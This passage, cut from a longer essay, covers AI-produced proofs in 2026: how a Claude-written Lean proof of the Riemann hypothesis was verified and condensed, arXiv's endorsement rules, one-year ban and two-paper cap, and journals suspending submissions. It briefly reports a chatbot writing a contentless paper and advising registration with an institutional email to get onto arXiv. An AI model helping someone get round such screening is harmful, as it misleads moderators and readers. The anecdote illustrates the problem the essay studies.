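Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the main checks, both ran the tests with Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, whose model also wrote the proof. This is less of a concern because ordinary checking programs produced the verdicts and both mathematicians published what others needed to repeat the tests. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people had compiled the files by the next day and obtained the same exported proof. These repeat runs would have exposed a false report from one agent.

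On 21 November the communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof and that it satisfied all four of Buzzard's criteria. The non-profit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO) and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the announcement. The announcement rests partly on con-leche and a related checker, con-ron. Each comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. To keep any malicious code in the Lean files from interfering, people ran the checkers on an exported copy that contained only the proof. The announcement mentions only the Riemann hypothesis, although the kernels also accepted the generalised one.

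A sceptic might still worry about Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which takes some expertise to read. Sutherland found a way around this by connecting the theorem to formally proved equivalents that do not mention zeros. One of them is due to Jeffrey Lagarias. Let Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

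Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) log Hₙ.

For n = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, just under the bound of about 28.32. A student can read every term in this inequality. If the definition of the zeta function were badly wrong, it would be very surprising for the Lean files to prove that the inequality is equivalent to the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

### From 17 million lines to 112,827

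Volunteers tried to make the files smaller so that people could study them. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that deleting everything the final theorems did not use would have cut the code by only about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Only one of the original files had any comments. The volunteers found that the final argument takes up 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of which Mathlib had never contained.

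On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, some colleagues and Claude released a complete rewrite. The shorter of its two editions has 112,827 lines, of which about 76,000 are code and the rest are comments or blank. The other edition has about 300,000 lines of code and more explanation for human readers. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, but Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can compile the new version in one or two hours if it already has Mathlib.

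Because the proof was in Lean, people only had to run the checks again after it was rewritten, whereas a rewritten 250,000-page prose proof would have needed a second round of refereeing. The five theorems had not changed, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six kernels had accepted the short edition by 26 November. It was about 150 times shorter than the original, but the rewriters said no mathematician had read it through.

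Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would translate to fewer than 1,300 pages of prose, based on how many pages the original code produced. That is probably too low. Sernau's team wrote the short edition to use as little code as possible, so each line may need more explanation than a line of the original.

### What people can read so far

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. The guide, written with Claude and two other AI tools, covers only the zeta function and deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces the proof of this bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

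*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a shorter derivation on 2 December. It follows the Lean proof, Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide, but Holtz states that it does not derive the necessary arithmetic bound. The illustrated guide also places the difficulty in that bound, and it separates the argument that the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis from the rest of the proof. Two kernels checked that argument on its own. Readers can now follow how the bound implies the theorem, but the proof of the bound is still mostly in Lean.

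People need to check these guides too. No kernel has checked Rubinstein's prose, and he calls it a working draft. Fukui mentions that AI agents produced a unit-by-unit reading of the short edition and that no human has refereed this reading. If such a guide explained a step wrongly, the theorem would still be true, but students would learn a wrong argument for it.

On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a public online collaboration between mathematicians. One of its goals is a human-readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres summarises, thinks that distilling the ideas will take years. They could both be right, since a much shorter proof may still be hard to understand.

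### A human proof from the same day

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, a leading number theorist, had already spent months on the draft. Some eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers using AI models had found problems in the proof. Masullo considers the manuscript far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

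Masullo's draft may still contain valuable ideas, and Conrad can ask him what he meant. But experts had read it for months without establishing whether the theorem was true, while Lean users established this in a day from Alpöge's archive, which none of them had read. Any mathematician who wanted only the answer would have been better off with the archive.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, had received a more traditional review. The computer-checked AI proof, released on 26 October, shows that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Clay problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

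A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof and accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

Experts have more to judge here than with the Riemann hypothesis, which can be stated in one line once Mathlib has defined the zeta function. Anyone claiming that a quantum theory exists must first define what counts as one. The official Clay problem requires properties at least as strong as those in certain standard lists of axioms, so someone has to compare any formal definition with what mathematicians and physicists mean. A kernel cannot make that comparison or detect a missing acknowledgement.

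Nobody has reviewed the credits for the Riemann hypothesis in the same way, although Rubinstein's guide includes a census of published results that the Lean proof uses. The Clay Institute may eventually need such a review. Fukui notes that the institute's prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. A Lean archive and a four-page note are unlikely to qualify by themselves.

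### Whether belief needs readers

Fukui concludes that checking a proof's correctness no longer requires peer review when the problem has an agreed formal statement. In 1979, however, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. They thought formal verification could never create the same confidence in computer programs, because hardly anyone would want to read or discuss the long, tedious derivations. De Millo and Lipton renewed the argument in November 2026.

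Fukui concludes that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would end up. People accepted the Riemann hypothesis because dozens of strangers looked for errors in the files, using programs written by still other people, and published the results. But the participants did not read the proof. Simplifying a proof used to require understanding it, yet Sernau's team and Claude simplified this one before any mathematician had read it through.

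Some reading was still essential. Experts had studied Mathlib's statement, and programmers had studied the kernels. These texts are tiny compared with the proof, and people use them repeatedly, so many readers have a reason to examine them. A formal proof can therefore do without readers if enough people have read the statement and the checking programs. For a 150-page proof in prose, the only process available is still the one that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described.

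Mathematicians can also use the theorem without reading its proof. For decades they have published results that begin "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis", and those results no longer need the assumption. For example, a quick test devised by Gary Miller checks whether a number n is prime by trying different starting values. If n is not prime, the generalised hypothesis guarantees that at least one starting value below 2(log n)² will reveal this. For a 100-digit number, that limit is at most about 106,000. Anyone who tries all these values without finding that n is composite can now be certain that it is prime. Other methods already gave this certainty, but this simple one is now proven to work.

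### What people lose without understanding

The geometer William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians mainly produce human understanding, which is more than a supply of true statements. The mathematician David Bessis takes a similar view. Thurston had learned this from experience. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly and in papers so hard to follow that other people left the field. They lacked his way of thinking about the theorems, and many assumed he would soon solve whatever was left.

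The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far had the opposite effect, since number theorists are rushing to work on it. But Thurston's main point still applies. People wanted a proof partly because they expected to learn from it why the primes behave as they do, and they did not learn that from 17 million uncommented lines.

Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why. He argues that someone has to close this gap because methods "only travel through minds", so nobody can use the idea of a chain of √X theta lifts on another problem unless a person understands why it works.

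This last claim may turn out to be false. Alpöge's December announcement about the abc conjecture suggests that a model might apply a method to a new problem while people are still trying to understand its first use. Nobody can judge this until the proofs appear. If it happens, finding further theorems will depend less on understanding than Fukui believes. People would still need understanding to know which questions are interesting or to enjoy the answers, and Thurston would have counted those among the main reasons for doing mathematics.

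Fukui also separates five jobs that journals have asked referees to do: judging whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can understand it, and, indirectly, who deserves credit. A kernel does the first and helps with the second. Nobody needed a referee to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis mattered. That leaves explanation and credit, and the usual rules for credit do not fit. Alpöge guided the work but did not understand all of it, Claude proposed a decisive step but has no career to advance, and the people who explain the proof will not have discovered it.

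### Who will do the explaining

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, expects people to keep doing good work when proofs are abundant. The work done in the two weeks after the release supports his view. Rubinstein wrote a guide within a day, three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project within four days, and Holtz wrote a short derivation, even though none of them could expect to be the first to prove anything famous.

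But the Riemann hypothesis is an unusually favourable case, because anyone who explains its proof will have a large audience. Most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts concern questions that a few dozen people care about. An expert may reasonably decide that explaining a model's proof of a minor lemma is not worth three months, especially since universities hire and promote people mainly for new theorems.

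Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes changing those incentives in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He argues that solving problems was always a stand-in for the real goal of improving human understanding, and that it stops being a good stand-in when a machine can produce proofs without any human understanding. He wants universities to give new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. Rubinstein's guide would be an obvious candidate once it is finished. However, committees would have to learn to judge such work, and AI models can also write fluent explanations.

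De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. People still study and play chess seriously, even though machines are now stronger players. This is only partly reassuring for mathematicians. Spectators pay to watch humans play each other, but nobody has shown that universities will pay as many people to understand theorems as they have paid to prove them.

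### Whether an unknown author would have been checked

Alpöge worked at Anthropic, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture he had published in July was correct, so experts had good reason to spend a day on the 17 million lines he released. Sutherland estimates that even checking the exported proof takes about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 50 with the fastest program. Fukui concedes that although the kernel would have given the same result for an unknown author's files, his evidence does not show whether dozens of people would have used their computers to check them.

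They might well have done so eventually. Lean users were willing to test David Budden's Navier–Stokes files in January. Budden was not an unknown author, but his claim was hard to believe, and testing it took little effort. An unknown author with a valid proof could also help by running the usual checks and publishing the logs and the exported file. A volunteer who repeated the checks successfully would have a remarkable result to report, and others would then repeat them too.

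Shorter proofs make it more practical to check claims from many unknown authors. If 1,000 of them each submitted a claimed proof as large as Sernau's short edition, and each proof took two hours to compile, one ordinary computer could test them all in about twelve weeks. A program could compare each statement with Mathlib's, and most false claims would fail without taking up an expert's time. A thousand archives like Alpöge's original, at 21 hours each, would take a powerful server more than two years. Unknown authors would therefore benefit from having a model shorten their proofs before they release them.

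This works only for problems whose statements other people have already written and examined. Mathlib had a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and Formal Conjectures has one of the magic-square problem that Fukui failed to solve. An unknown author who proves an ordinary lemma usually has to write the formal statement too. A program can check the proof, but the author still has to persuade someone to read the statement, probably without a famous problem to attract them.

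## arXiv's limits on submissions

Newcomers need an endorsement from an established author before they can post a proof on arXiv. In 2026 arXiv made endorsement harder to get, announced a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper, and limited everyone to two submissions a month. These rules reduce the load on arXiv's volunteer moderators, but none requires anyone to have read the proof.

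### Endorsement and moderation

An endorser is someone who has recently written a certain number of arXiv papers in the same area. arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse to endorse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field. It does not expect them to read the paper in detail or check that it is correct.

Until January, people with an email address from a university or research institution could usually submit to arXiv without an endorser. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, learned how easily a chatbot could help someone exploit this when his son asked one, during a hike, how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Singh (2025) reports that the chatbot took less than five minutes to produce a professional-looking paper with no technical content. It recommended arXiv and advised registering with an institutional email address.

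Since 21 January 2026, an institutional email address has not been enough by itself for automatic endorsement. According to arXiv's page *Math Endorsement*, a mathematician may get it with an institutional address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. Others need an endorser. Liam Price, the amateur who obtained the first proof of Erdős problem 1196 from a chatbot, has seven co-authors on the resulting paper. Without a university address, he would still need an endorser the first time he submitted a paper himself.

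A moderator then decides whether the paper is suitable. Moderators look for original, substantive research, professional language and proper references, and they may decline a paper that needs a lot of revision. They scan it for signs that its author doesn't know the field, such as an abstract claiming that Einstein was wrong. Ginsparg calls this "the one look approximation to peer review". It works less well on AI-written papers. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and even single paragraphs can look reasonable, and that a moderator may not notice a problem without following the logic.

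### The one-year ban

In May, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for papers containing "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked a model's output. His examples, listed by 404 Media, include hallucinated references, which cite works that do not exist, and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise the summary or a note telling the author to fill in real numbers. The authors may not post on arXiv for a year. After that, a reputable journal or conference must accept their papers before they can post them there.

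arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work. After three such papers, arXiv typically lifts the restriction. Sigurðsson presented the ban as enforcement of existing standards. A detection program looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that get through. According to the technology site techyes, a moderator has to document each case and the section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes the penalty. Authors can appeal.

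In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites work by Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others. These researchers found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025, and they expect thousands of arXiv papers a year to contain some. Richardson doubts that arXiv can judge so many cases and hear the appeals. He argues that if it punishes only a few cases, careless authors will have little reason to change.

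The ban could also increase the work of referees. Moderators could often judge a paper at a glance, but Greiffenhagen's interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours refereeing one. At that rate, three papers from a suspended author would take 24 to 30 hours to referee, even if the first journal accepted each of them.

### Two papers a month

On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone can produce independent papers. Previously, moderators restricted the few people who went well beyond that limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

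Gault (2026) quotes more of arXiv's reasons. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies that authors had split into several papers, and more dense AI-written papers. Dietterich said a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many poor papers, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. In September, submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers.

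The table combines arXiv's own counts with figures from Singh and Times Higher Education.

| Month | Submissions | Rule introduced since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | |
| March 2026 | more than 30,000 | Stricter endorsement |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | One-year ban |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | Two papers a month |

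Submissions to arXiv grew by an average of about 10 percent a year from 2016 to 2024, then by about 40 percent a year over the next two years. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years while other categories doubled. By this account, mathematics also grew quickly, but much less than AI research.

The rejection rate has also climbed sharply since 2023, according to Ginsparg's data, and Sigurðsson says the number of papers held for a closer look has risen even faster. Neither gives a figure for mathematics, and a rise in rejections there would be weak evidence of false proofs anyway, because moderators don't check proofs.

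*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, 4 percent more than in September. This does not prove that the cap failed, since the total might have risen further without it. But if nobody submitted more than two papers, October's submissions came from at least 21,076 people, and a cap on each person cannot do much about growth from many people sending one or two papers each. Ginsparg said in 2025 that new submitters were the main source of the surge. In 2026, after arXiv had tightened endorsement, Dietterich blamed a small group of prolific authors. Both may have been right at the time, but outsiders cannot check unless arXiv publishes the number of papers per submitter.

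### What happens to a long false proof

Suppose a non-specialist author has a 150-page AI-written proof with a fatal error on page 90. A colleague who has written enough arXiv papers can endorse the author in good faith without reading that far. The moderator sees a competent abstract and a suitable subject. The moderator may be suspicious if the paper claims to settle a famous problem, as the reviewer of Fukui's magic-square proof was, but is less likely to be suspicious of a proof of an obscure lemma.

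The ban would probably not apply either. Removing a chatbot's leftover remarks takes a minute, and a program can confirm that every cited paper exists. It is much harder to confirm that a cited paper contains the theorem the proof needs. A search for invented papers would have found nothing wrong with ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 in First Proof's June round, because the paper it cited was real but did not contain the theorem.

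Ginsparg has been working on detectors that examine features such as text density, the pattern of common words and chatbots' frequent use of bullet points. He wants to use them to choose which papers a person should examine more closely, not to reject papers automatically. But a correct AI-written proof can have the same style as a false one. Many authors now acknowledge using AI, so a detector that flagged all their papers would leave moderators with thousands to examine.

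Under arXiv's ban, an author who forgets to delete a chatbot's closing question may lose access for a year even if the proof is correct. The ban can also miss a false proof posted by someone who cannot follow the argument but has removed such traces from the text. It does give authors a reason to look at every page before posting, and some will find mathematical errors when they do, though non-specialists are the least likely to find them.

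The cap applies regardless of length. An author can post two 150-page proofs every month, or 3,600 pages a year, without exceeding it. Reading those pages at the pace of First Proof's referees in June would take at least 450 working days. An author with three five-page notes, however, has to hold one back until the following month. The cap may also encourage longer papers, because an author with six short AI-written proofs can combine them into one submission.

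Richardson says that arXiv's stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, but that in some fields, such as AI, having a paper on arXiv has become a mark of status. Readers who see it that way may give an unread proof more credit than arXiv's moderators intended.

arXiv already requires authors to disclose significant use of AI tools and take full responsibility for the contents of their papers. It could also ask who has read the proof from beginning to end, as some of the disclosure rules that mathematicians have since proposed would do. Moderators could not easily verify the answer, but readers would at least know what the author claimed.

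### Objections from prolific authors

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. According to Avasthi, arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Avasthi notes that members of a paper mill, a business that sells fake or worthless papers, can take turns submitting in the same way. Thirty people who each submitted two papers a month could post 720 in a year.

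Avasthi thinks the cap will instead hurt honest researchers, such as a group that finishes three papers at once after two years of work or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. A rejected submission also counts toward the limit of two, so authors have a reason to hold back unusual work. More broadly, Avasthi objects that arXiv now sets the pace of science by how much its volunteers can read. Avasthi argues that if a small group of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against that group.

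arXiv's answer is that moderators' time is scarce and should be shared fairly. It counts rejections because they take up that time too, and it tells people with conference deadlines to plan ahead. It had also already tried something close to Avasthi's alternative, since moderators used to limit individual submitters at their own discretion. Someone had to make each of those decisions, whereas a program can count to two.

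The cap is probably a small inconvenience for mathematicians, since few of them wrote more than 24 papers a year before AI, and updates to existing papers don't count. It most restricts authors who can now produce a new theorem every few days, and some of those theorems will be right. Times Higher Education reports that prolific authors say their output can be explained, but moderators have no more time to review the papers even if the explanation is good.

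Avasthi would rather have arXiv fast-track papers that link their claims to material others can inspect, such as data, code and a record of what the AI tools did. Software would check this material first. Proofs seldom rely on raw data, so the natural equivalent in mathematics is a Lean certificate. arXiv could exempt a paper from the cap if it included one for its main theorem. This would reward authors for doing the most useful check, although someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper.

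### Objections from outside universities

Endorsement is a bigger obstacle for people without academic contacts. arXiv advises newcomers to find an endorser they know personally. A student can ask a supervisor, but an amateur may have to write to strangers, and arXiv considers it inappropriate to email many of them at once.

In January an independent researcher complained to arXiv that the rule disadvantages people like them, and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv would review a first paper itself. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to the researcher's *Open Letter* (2026), arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and did not address the substance of the complaint. The letter gives only one side of the exchange, but it identifies a real drawback of the rule. Because an endorser vouches for a person's place in the field, the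 rule may block an outsider with a correct proof while admitting a well-connected author with a false one.

The proposed route would be fairer to outsiders, but it would give arXiv's staff and moderators the work that endorsers now do unpaid. When people complained about the ban, Sigurðsson defended it in a post quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, saying that critics don't see the papers arXiv rejects, some of which are "really really egregious". He said the extra penalties were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly.

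A Lean certificate could help here too. A busy mathematician who would not read sixty pages for a stranger might read a ten-line formal statement and run Lean to check the proof. arXiv does not ask for a certificate, but an endorser could.

### Where refused papers go

arXiv tells people who cannot find an endorser that they may post their papers on their own websites or send them to journals. Other repositories are also open to them. The independent researcher's letter, for example, is on Zenodo, a general repository. OpenAI put its 722 manuscripts in a repository of its own, five days after the cap took effect. At two a month, one person would have needed about thirty years to submit them all to arXiv.

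Some smaller preprint servers were struggling before arXiv introduced its new rules. In August 2025 the engineering server engrXiv (2025) reported a wave of AI-written submissions, often from self-described independent researchers, some of whom may not have been real. The papers were wearing out its volunteers. The server also pays to host each paper that gets through and to give it a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easier to cite.

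Nobody has publicly traced how many of the papers arXiv rejects reappear elsewhere. A rejected proof that is then sent to a journal takes more expert time than it would have at arXiv, and by late 2026 some journals were so short of that time that they stopped taking new submissions.

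## Probability journals suspend new submissions

From 19 October to 8 November 2026, the journal *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics* accepted no new submissions. Five other probability and statistics journals took part in the same initiative. Their complaint was that editors and referees had more papers than they could review carefully, not that any particular proof was false.

### What the journals did

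EDP Sciences announced the closure to new submissions in its journal *ESAIM*. The notice lists the other journals as the *Electronic Journal of Probability*, *Electronic Communications in Probability*, *Stochastic Processes and their Applications*, *Bernoulli* and the probability series of the *Annales de l'Institut Henri Poincaré*. EDP Sciences attributes the surge in submissions largely to AI but gives no submission figures, and it gives closing dates only for its own journal. Authors could still submit revisions, and referees kept reviewing the papers they already had. The editors planned to use the three weeks to reconsider the journal's scope, its guidance on AI and how it handles the volume of submissions.

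New rules at *Bernoulli* apply to papers submitted from 8 November. The policy, published in the Bernoulli Society's *Bernoulli Journal Information*, requires authors to verify any AI-assisted material, "fully understand the work they submit" and make it comprehensible to human readers. Every paper must include a statement about AI use, even if its authors used none. Referees may use AI tools to check proofs and references, but they must tell the editors which tools they used and rely on their own expertise to judge novelty and importance.

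*Bernoulli* also generally limits papers to 25 pages. Without an exception, most of a 150-page proof would have to go in an online supplement, which a referee would still need to read if the theorem depended on it.

Mathematics journals had closed to submissions before. *Notes on Number Theory and Discrete Mathematics* (NNTDM), which volunteers edit, took no new papers from 1 December 2025 to 1 February 2026, saying it had more submissions than its editors and referees could handle. Four months after the journal reopened, its *Temporary pause in new manuscript submissions* announced a three-month closure for the same reason. Journals in other fields are also restricting submissions. On 4 November the *American Journal of Political Science* announced a cap in *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), which begins with AI's effect on tasks such as assembling a literature review.

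The best available figures for mathematics come from arXiv, whose mathematics section received 4,040 papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, an increase of 56 percent (Craven, 2026, *Where will all the papers go?*). Comparing only two months may exaggerate the trend, but authors send many of these papers to journals a few weeks later. In economics, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026, *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*) describes the submission data as less dramatic, but estimates that between a quarter and half of working papers showed signs of AI writing by the summer.

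### Why refereeing gives way first

An author with an AI model can produce a long proof in an afternoon, but checking it still takes unpaid expert hours. At four pages an hour, a referee needs

30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 hours for a 30-page paper, and

150 ÷ 4 = 37.5 hours for a 150-page paper.

That is about 8 hours for the short paper and 38, or a full working week, for the long one. The first figure is close to what Greiffenhagen's interviewees reported, but the second is probably too low for a dense proof. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) warn in *Managing Verification Debt* that length is a poor guide to checking time, because a short passage can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate.

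Suppose a journal receives 100 papers a year, each 30 pages long, and its referees read four pages an hour. Reading them all takes 750 hours, which is all the time the referees have. If submissions double, the journal needs 1,500 hours. Referees could read eight pages an hour, but they would miss more errors. If they keep to four, the backlog grows by 100 papers a year, and a paper submitted two years later waits about two years before anyone starts reading it. If the 100 extra papers are 150 pages each, the journal needs 4,500 hours, six times what it has.

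The median time from submission to acceptance was already 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* and 17 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*, according to the American Mathematical Society's 2025 figures, cited in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026).

A short closure does little to reduce such a backlog. The journal in this example, which receives twice its usual submissions, would clear about six papers during a three-week closure, roughly as many as its backlog gains in three weeks when it is open. That benefit disappears if authors hold their papers and submit them on the day it reopens. The editors' new policies will matter much more than the closure.

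Recruiting more referees is also getting harder. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large submission system used by many journals. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of invitations to review more than doubled, while the share accepted fell from 43 to 22 percent. At those rates, an editor needs four or five invitations to find a willing referee, up from two or three.

### Which papers go unread

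When referees can read only half the papers, editors have to choose which half before anyone has checked the proofs. They have to judge by how plausible each paper looks, which most disadvantages unknown authors.

Suppose that 80 of the journal's original 100 papers came from authors the editors knew and 20 from unknown authors, and that referees read them all. After submissions double, 120 come from known authors and 80 from unknown ones. The editors expect 60 percent of the known authors' papers to be worth publishing, but only 20 percent of the others. To find as many good papers as possible, they use all 100 readings on papers by known authors. They reject all 80 papers from unknown authors unread, including about 16 good ones. An unknown author's chance of being read has fallen from 100 percent to zero, although the average quality of such papers may not have changed.

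Real editors are less mechanical than this, but length makes the problem worse. A 150-page paper takes as many hours to review as five 30-page papers, and if those five came from known authors, three would be worth publishing. An editor who only counted good papers would therefore reject the long one even if it were certain to be right. Only an important theorem could justify the hours, and many people who claim important theorems are wrong, as the reviewer of Fukui's magic-square paper pointed out.

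Good writing used to help unknown authors somewhat. But Achim cites research by Kusumegi and colleagues, which found that AI-assisted manuscripts with more sophisticated writing were less likely to be published, while the opposite was true of papers people wrote themselves. Editors who can no longer learn much from the prose have more reason to look at the author's name.

### Achim's model of peer review

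Peter Achim of the University of York argues that making papers easier to produce can damage refereeing even if the number of researchers stays the same. In his model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor does not. The editor can see only a paper's scope, meaning how much it attempts, which researchers choose. The editor announces in advance how closely referees will examine papers of each scope, aiming to maximize "verified value", the expected scientific contribution that reviewing establishes. Referees commit their hours before they know which papers they will receive, and they commit more when the average hour establishes more verified value.

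The editor would like to direct more valuable scrutiny to the stronger researchers. To do this, she can reserve it for ambitious papers, provided that weaker researchers find such papers too costly to write. Let x be a paper's scope and r the depth of review it receives, with H marking the combination meant for stronger researchers and L the one meant for weaker ones. A weaker researcher will not imitate a stronger one if

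v(x_H, r_H) − v(x_L, r_L) ≤ c(x_H) − c(x_L).

The left side is what the weaker researcher gains from the review that ambitious papers receive. The right side is the extra effort of writing an ambitious paper.

For example, suppose the gain is worth 3 units of effort, the ordinary scope is 1 and writing a paper of scope x takes x² units. A scope of 2 is enough to deter imitation, because it takes 4 − 1 = 3 extra units. If AI cuts the effort for all papers to a fifth, the editor has to demand a scope of 4, since (16 − 1)/5 = 3. If AI cuts it to one thirty-third, she has to demand a scope of 10. Referees must then examine papers that attempt five times as much as before, only so that the editor can tell the authors apart.

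Achim proves that keeping any fixed gain of this kind eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The editor can instead make the two kinds of review more alike. She gives strong papers less scrutiny, even though it would establish the most there, because closer scrutiny would attract imitators. She gives weak papers more scrutiny than they merit, so that their authors have less reason to imitate strong ones.

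Beyond some level of technology, reviewers working a fixed number of hours therefore establish no more knowledge as writing papers gets easier, and may establish less, even if the editor always chooses the best policy. The proof compares two dates after that point. Any policy that deters weaker researchers at the later date, when writing takes less effort, would also have deterred them at the earlier one. The editor could have used the later policy earlier, so her best result cannot have improved.

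Referees respond by giving less time, which adds to the loss. Suppose that quadrupling their hours would double the verified knowledge, and that the burden of giving one more hour rises in proportion to the hours already given. If papers become easier to write and this reduces what referees can establish in a fixed number of hours by 3 percent, they give about 2 percent fewer hours, and verified knowledge falls by about 4 percent in total.

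The decline may stop if the editor starts treating all researchers alike. Achim needs further assumptions for it to continue indefinitely, including that stronger researchers' work is especially suited to wide scope and lighter scrutiny. If the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to write would never reduce reviewer time or verified knowledge.

### How well the model fits AI-written proofs

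The model gives no threshold for how easy writing must become before the decline starts, so nobody can use it to show that mathematics has reached that point. It also assumes that technology that makes papers easier to write does not make them easier to referee. That is reasonable when a person reads prose, but not when a program checks a Lean proof.

The assumption that authors know how good their work is fits specialists much better than people who post proofs they cannot follow. A non-specialist who chooses a famous problem may believe the proof is right, so an editor can infer little from that choice about whether it is. The editor's problem is more basic than the one Achim studies, because even the author doesn't know whether the proof is right.

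A fall in verified knowledge does not necessarily leave science as a whole worse off, because researchers save time when papers become easier to write. Achim leaves open whether the time saved outweighs the loss.

In the model, a higher fee for more ambitious papers could restore the original deterrent however cheap writing becomes. At one thirty-third of the original costs, a paper of scope 2 costs only about 0.09 more to write than one of scope 1, so a fee of 2.91 on the more ambitious paper would bring the difference back to 3. A flat submission fee would not, because it would apply equally to both papers. Existing fees are typically flat. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6 percent charged for submission, with a median fee of $143. In mathematics, a fee that rose with a paper's ambition might discourage careless submissions, but it would also be a burden on an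 amateur who has a correct proof but no grant.

### Where the extra papers will go

David Craven, a group theorist at the University of Birmingham, expects the sheer number of papers to overwhelm journals. He points out that even a mathematician who devises and writes a whole proof may now finish in half the time by having a model search the literature, test lemmas and speed up computations. He can also get a model to write a decent 20-page paper on a small question in his field with a single request. He thinks he could produce two useful papers in a day and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. If both had 20 pages, a referee reading four pages an hour would need ten hours to read them, so one expert working this way could keep more than one full-time referee busy.

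Craven does not think journals can absorb even a 50 percent increase in submissions. But researchers will keep submitting papers, because hiring and promotion committees treat work as worthless unless a journal has accepted it. AI companies don't need that acceptance, and a press release serves OpenAI better than a journal article would, so Craven asks why anyone should submit a model's output to a journal. If AI companies skipped journals, referees would be spared OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, but they would still receive papers from postdocs who use the same model and need publications to get jobs.

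He also doubts that the new authors will serve as referees. Editors tend to invite people they know or whose papers they find in a search, and they will avoid those who seem to have relied on a model for everything. More invitations will therefore go to the same experts, who referee partly because other people referee their papers. That arrangement stops working when an author can submit ten papers a year without being qualified to review any.

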